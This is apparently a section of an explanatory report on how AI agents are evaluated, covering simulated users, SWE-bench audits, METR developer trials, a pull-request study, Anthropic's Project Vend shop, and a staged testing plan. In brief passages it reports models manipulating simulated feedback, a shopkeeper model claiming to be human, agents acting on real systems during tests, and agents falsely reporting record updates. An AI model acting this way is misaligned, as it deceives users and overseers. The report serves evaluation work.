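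A simulator that is accurate enough removes most of the difficulty of training on real experience. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, against a varied population of opponents, and did not learn further during the races. The conditions were unusually good because, unlike a robot in a kitchen, the agent could crash as often as necessary and the rules and physics of its races stayed the same.

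### Practice with simulated users

Conversation has the same problem, since training an unfinished assistant on real users would waste the time of thousands of people. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate the user instead. Ordinary training rewards a reply judged on its own, which favours a complete answer over a question. CollabLLM continues the simulated conversation several times after each candidate reply and rewards the reply according to how those conversations turn out. A question can then receive a higher reward than a wrong guess, even though it delays the answer by one turn.

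The team had 201 people work with an assistant on writing tasks. Compared with the baseline assistants, the trained one increased users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. So training with a simulator can help real users even though simulated users are more patient and forthcoming than people. Carroll and colleagues found something similar in Overcooked, where practice with a rough model of a human cook made agents better partners for people.

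Neither result shows that more intensive training of this kind would keep helping. With enough practice, a model may find bad behaviour that its simulated user doesn't object to, and models trained on simulated feedback have already learned to manipulate that feedback. Developers can limit this by varying the simulated users and checking regularly with real people, as they would for a test.

### The case for recorded data

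Recordings are cheaper and safer to collect than an agent's own attempts. A company can reuse them for every new model, inspect them for errors before training, and gather them from people already doing the job. When an agent that gives medical advice learns from recordings, no patient receives advice from a policy that is still being trained.

Gazi and colleagues describe phone apps that choose when to send people a health message. Reinforcement learning could find the best moments for each person, but every badly timed message is a burden, and someone who gets too many will delete the app, so the agent stops receiving data from the people it served worst. Records from earlier users help, though those users may differ from the new ones, and the technology and people's habits change within a few years. The researchers therefore recommend cycles in which an agent learns cautiously while in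 use, then people analyse the data and replace the agent with a revised version.

The successful methods in other fields also combine recorded data with the agent's own attempts. The Qwen3 model and the one from Thinking Machines both learned from a teacher's written answers before they practised, and *π\*0.6* started from recorded data. Recordings make an agent competent enough to learn from its own attempts, and those attempts can then be used to find what the recordings lack. How much an agent should practise depends on how serious its mistakes would be. A coding agent can break a copy of a program ten thousand times in an afternoon, but a hospital may not accept even one avoidable error for the sake of training.

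## What benchmark scores predict about results in use

A company choosing a coding agent can easily look up benchmark scores, but it wants to know how much work the agent will save. A score has predictive validity if differences in the score correlate with differences in an outcome measured outside the test. If an agent scores 60% on a benchmark, the company may expect it to finish about 60% of the company's own tasks, or only to do better than an agent that scored 50%. Scores can rank agents correctly even if they overstate or understate how many tasks each agent will finish.

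Complaints about the level are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and concludes that systems with strong scores often failed to be reliably useful. A collection of cases can't show how often this happens, and the cause may differ from case to case. An agent may do worse at the company than on the benchmark for at least four reasons:

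- The test lacked interaction. For example, nobody answered the agent's questions or reacted to its work.
- The scoring was narrow. A program checked that the code ran correctly, but the company also needs code that its staff can maintain.
- Some test items were faulty, or the model had seen the answers in training.
- The company's tasks are of a different kind, for instance because its programs are older and larger.

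The lack of interaction is the only problem with these benchmarks that supports the argument against static tests. A developer could deal with the other problems through better scoring, new questions or a different selection of tasks, while keeping the test static.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and the description of a problem that a person once fixed, and succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. The tasks don't change, but the agent can run its code and react to the result, so in this respect the benchmark is a closed-loop test. It doesn't include a person who replies to the agent.

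METR (2026) compared the hidden tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They would have accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

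This gap comes from the scoring, not from a lack of interaction, because both verdicts concern the same finished patch. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. Interaction would probably have made the gap smaller. A human contributor normally reads the maintainer's comments and tries again, but the agents had only one attempt, so METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do.

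How models are scored may also affect their rankings, since GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. METR considers the newer comparison more reliable than a similar one it made earlier, which used 18 much larger tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers.

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen to 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests used a function called "get_annotation",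 which was not named in the task description, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. If models could pass those 82 only by knowing what the tests required, the highest possible score without that knowledge would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to it.

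OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter it had learned from the software's release notes, which the tests required but the description omitted.

Faulty tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, but the audit doesn't establish which effect is larger. Faulty tests also complicate METR's result, which assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR found only one exception when it checked 27 tasks, but with so few tasks, the true share of exceptions could be as high as 19%. The more good patches the tests reject, the smaller the real gap between test results and maintainers' decisions.

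Neither problem depends on an agent's actions changing its later inputs, so the audit is not evidence for the argument against static tests. It is indirectly related to that argument, though. OpenAI later pointed out that the problems and tests in such benchmarks come from collaboration between people, often after long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Details settled in those exchanges may be missing from the description the model receives. A fuller description would fix that without making the test interactive.

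### Experienced developers with and without AI

METR's best-known study measured how long tasks took, not how many were solved. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). At the time, the best models could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

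These two results are compatible because a benchmark score doesn't include the time a developer spends instructing the agent and checking its work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and an agent solves half of such tasks. The developer lets the agent try first, and does the task by hand if it fails. If instructing and checking take 20 minutes, the average task takes 20 + 30 = 50 minutes, 17% less than without the agent. If they take 35 minutes, the average is 65 minutes, 8% more than without the agent.

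That time was spent on interaction, so the trial supports the argument that interaction matters better than the patch comparison does. But it doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from interaction. The developers knew their projects very well, had their own standards for finished work, and chose tasks unlike those in the benchmark, all of which may have affected their speed.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.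 The experiment therefore lacked tasks on which AI would save the most time, and METR believes the true speedup is probably larger. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some people from taking part.

The developers had adapted to the tools, and this changed which tasks entered the experiment. Asking developers how much AI helps them is not a reliable substitute for measuring it. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast, but METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

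### Twice as many pull requests

A much more favourable result comes from a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is lower, at 1.46 times. This estimate compares developers' output before and after they took up AI, and adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

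The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat, but this means the share of rejected or abandoned work grew from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality if people check less. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 8% to 14% of people's changes, depending on the kind of change.

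Developers wrote about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI and twice as many after about nine months. They may have learned how to work with the tools, which a test of the model alone can't measure. Pull requests measure activity, and nobody measured the value of the extra code, but such a large increase would be hard to explain if agents' mistakes usually cancelled out their help. A developer can correct an agent, give it more information or discard its work, so interaction can make an agent more useful than its score on a single attempt suggests.

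But the models improved over the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they looked for a jump in August 2025, a month without a new model, they found one as large as those after real releases. The study therefore doesn't show whether models with higher benchmark scores brought larger gains.

The effect of AI on output seems to depend a good deal on the kind of work. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by an estimated 12% in older ones, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial used developers with long experience of established projects, which may explain part of the disagreement. The company studied also didn't limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound for the industry.

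### A shop run by a language model

Some jobs can't easily be divided into tasks that can be graded pass or fail. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation of such a business. In the real shop, the model chose the stock, set prices, and dealt with customers by text message, while people filled the shelves.

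According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop run by the model lost money. The model passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Customers also persuaded it to give discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days. For a while it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

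Anthropic's December follow-up to *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Weeks with a loss became rare. The model could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most useful changes. A second agent, acting as the shop's chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the second agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It was based on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

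The shop still needed people to step in. Both agents were ready to sign a contract that set the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. The shopkeeper agent declared an employee the new chief executive because of an unsupported claim about a vote. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later persuaded it to give them free goods.

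A static question could have tested the soft-drink offer or the onion contract, but somebody would first have had to think of it. The return of the discount codes is different because it happened after days of contact with customers who kept asking. The experiment is useful for finding failures to test for, but it is poor evidence about their causes. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, and employees had grown tired of asking for discounts by then, so part of the improvement may have come from the change in customers' behavior. Neither report compares the shop's profits with scores on the simulated version, so the experiment also doesn't establish how well a simulation predicts results in a real shop.

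### How well static scores rank agents

Static tests are cheap to run, repeatable and safe. A model that only answers questions cannot affect real systems, but several laboratories disclosed in 2026 that agents had done so during tests. If static scores ranked agents in the same order as their performance in use, a developer could rely on those scores for most decisions and run interactive tests only on the highest-scoring agents.

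Scores on static benchmarks and agent tests should agree to some extent because, as *PACE* (2026) argues, both kinds of test draw on the same abilities. Fixing a bug, for example, requires planning, writing code and checking it, and static tests measure all three. The paper also cites analyses in which combined static scores predicted how highly people rated the models.

The best direct evidence comes from *AgentVQA* (2026), a static test of questions about images. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on its spatial planning questions as on SpatialWorld, a closed-loop benchmark (rank correlation 0.895, 95% interval about 0.66 to 0.97). Spatial planning was the category closest to the closed-loop tasks, and results in the other categories agreed less with those tasks. Correlations were similar for assistants in smart glasses (0.78) and driving plans (0.90), each based on eight systems.

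*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports only weak correlations between static tests and agent tasks across ten models. But its static tests measured only the understanding of long texts, which is a small part of coding or using tools. The paper also compares the absolute differences between pairs of models, ignoring which model is ahead, so its correlations don't show whether the two kinds of test rank the models similarly.

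A low correlation can have causes other than interaction. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares models' scores on the same static questions when a program queries them directly and when the questions go through the public chatbot. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.52 across nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on two of them but only 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Most strong models do well on GSM8K, so small differences in score may change their order.

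Agents' rankings can also differ from one interactive test to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects published rank correlations for agents, including a range of 0.32 to 0.85 across six benchmarks. The comparison with static tests is rough because the models and tasks differ, but a static test that closely matches the job seems able to predict an interactive result about as well as another interactive test can.

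As with the driving plans, a high correlation across strong and weak systems doesn't show that a test can distinguish between the best ones. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) also calls for incremental validity, meaning that a score should add information beyond the model's general capability. A company choosing among the three best models needs that added information.

Static checks of an agent's instructions deserve less trust. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) looked at 62 "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular job. The scores that packages received in review had almost no correlation (about −0.02) with how much the packages helped agents that used them.

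### From static questions to limited use

A developer can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest and moving to the next only if the agent does well enough.

1. Ask static questions, preferably unpublished ones that resemble the job. They establish whether the model has the necessary knowledge and can manage single steps, and they eliminate weak candidates at little cost.
2. Let the agent act in an isolated copy of its future surroundings, several times per task and from varied starting points. This establishes whether it recovers from its own mistakes and how consistently it succeeds. The developer should check the record of its actions as well as the result. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, found agents that claimed to have updated a record without ever using the tool for it. (He works for a company that develops such tests.)
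3. Add users. Simulated ones can cover many situations, and a smaller sample of people, some of whom try to mislead the agent, establishes whether the simulated results hold. With τ-bench, they often did not.
4. Give the agent real tasks as they arrive, but have a person approve each action before it takes effect. This establishes whether the agent can handle the actual mix of work and meet the standards of the people who will use it. It can't show where uncorrected mistakes would have led.
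5. Let the agent act without approval for a small, randomly chosen group of users, with a spending limit and only actions that staff can undo. Comparing this group with the others establishes whether the agent improves the outcome that matters, and a long enough trial can show how people adapt to it.

Even the last stage provides little evidence about rare, serious failures. If an agent completes 1,000 runs without a serious failure, and the runs are independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 100,000 runs a month, that would be 300 serious failures a month. If the 1,000 runs come from only 20 customers, they are probably not independent, and the true rate could be even higher.
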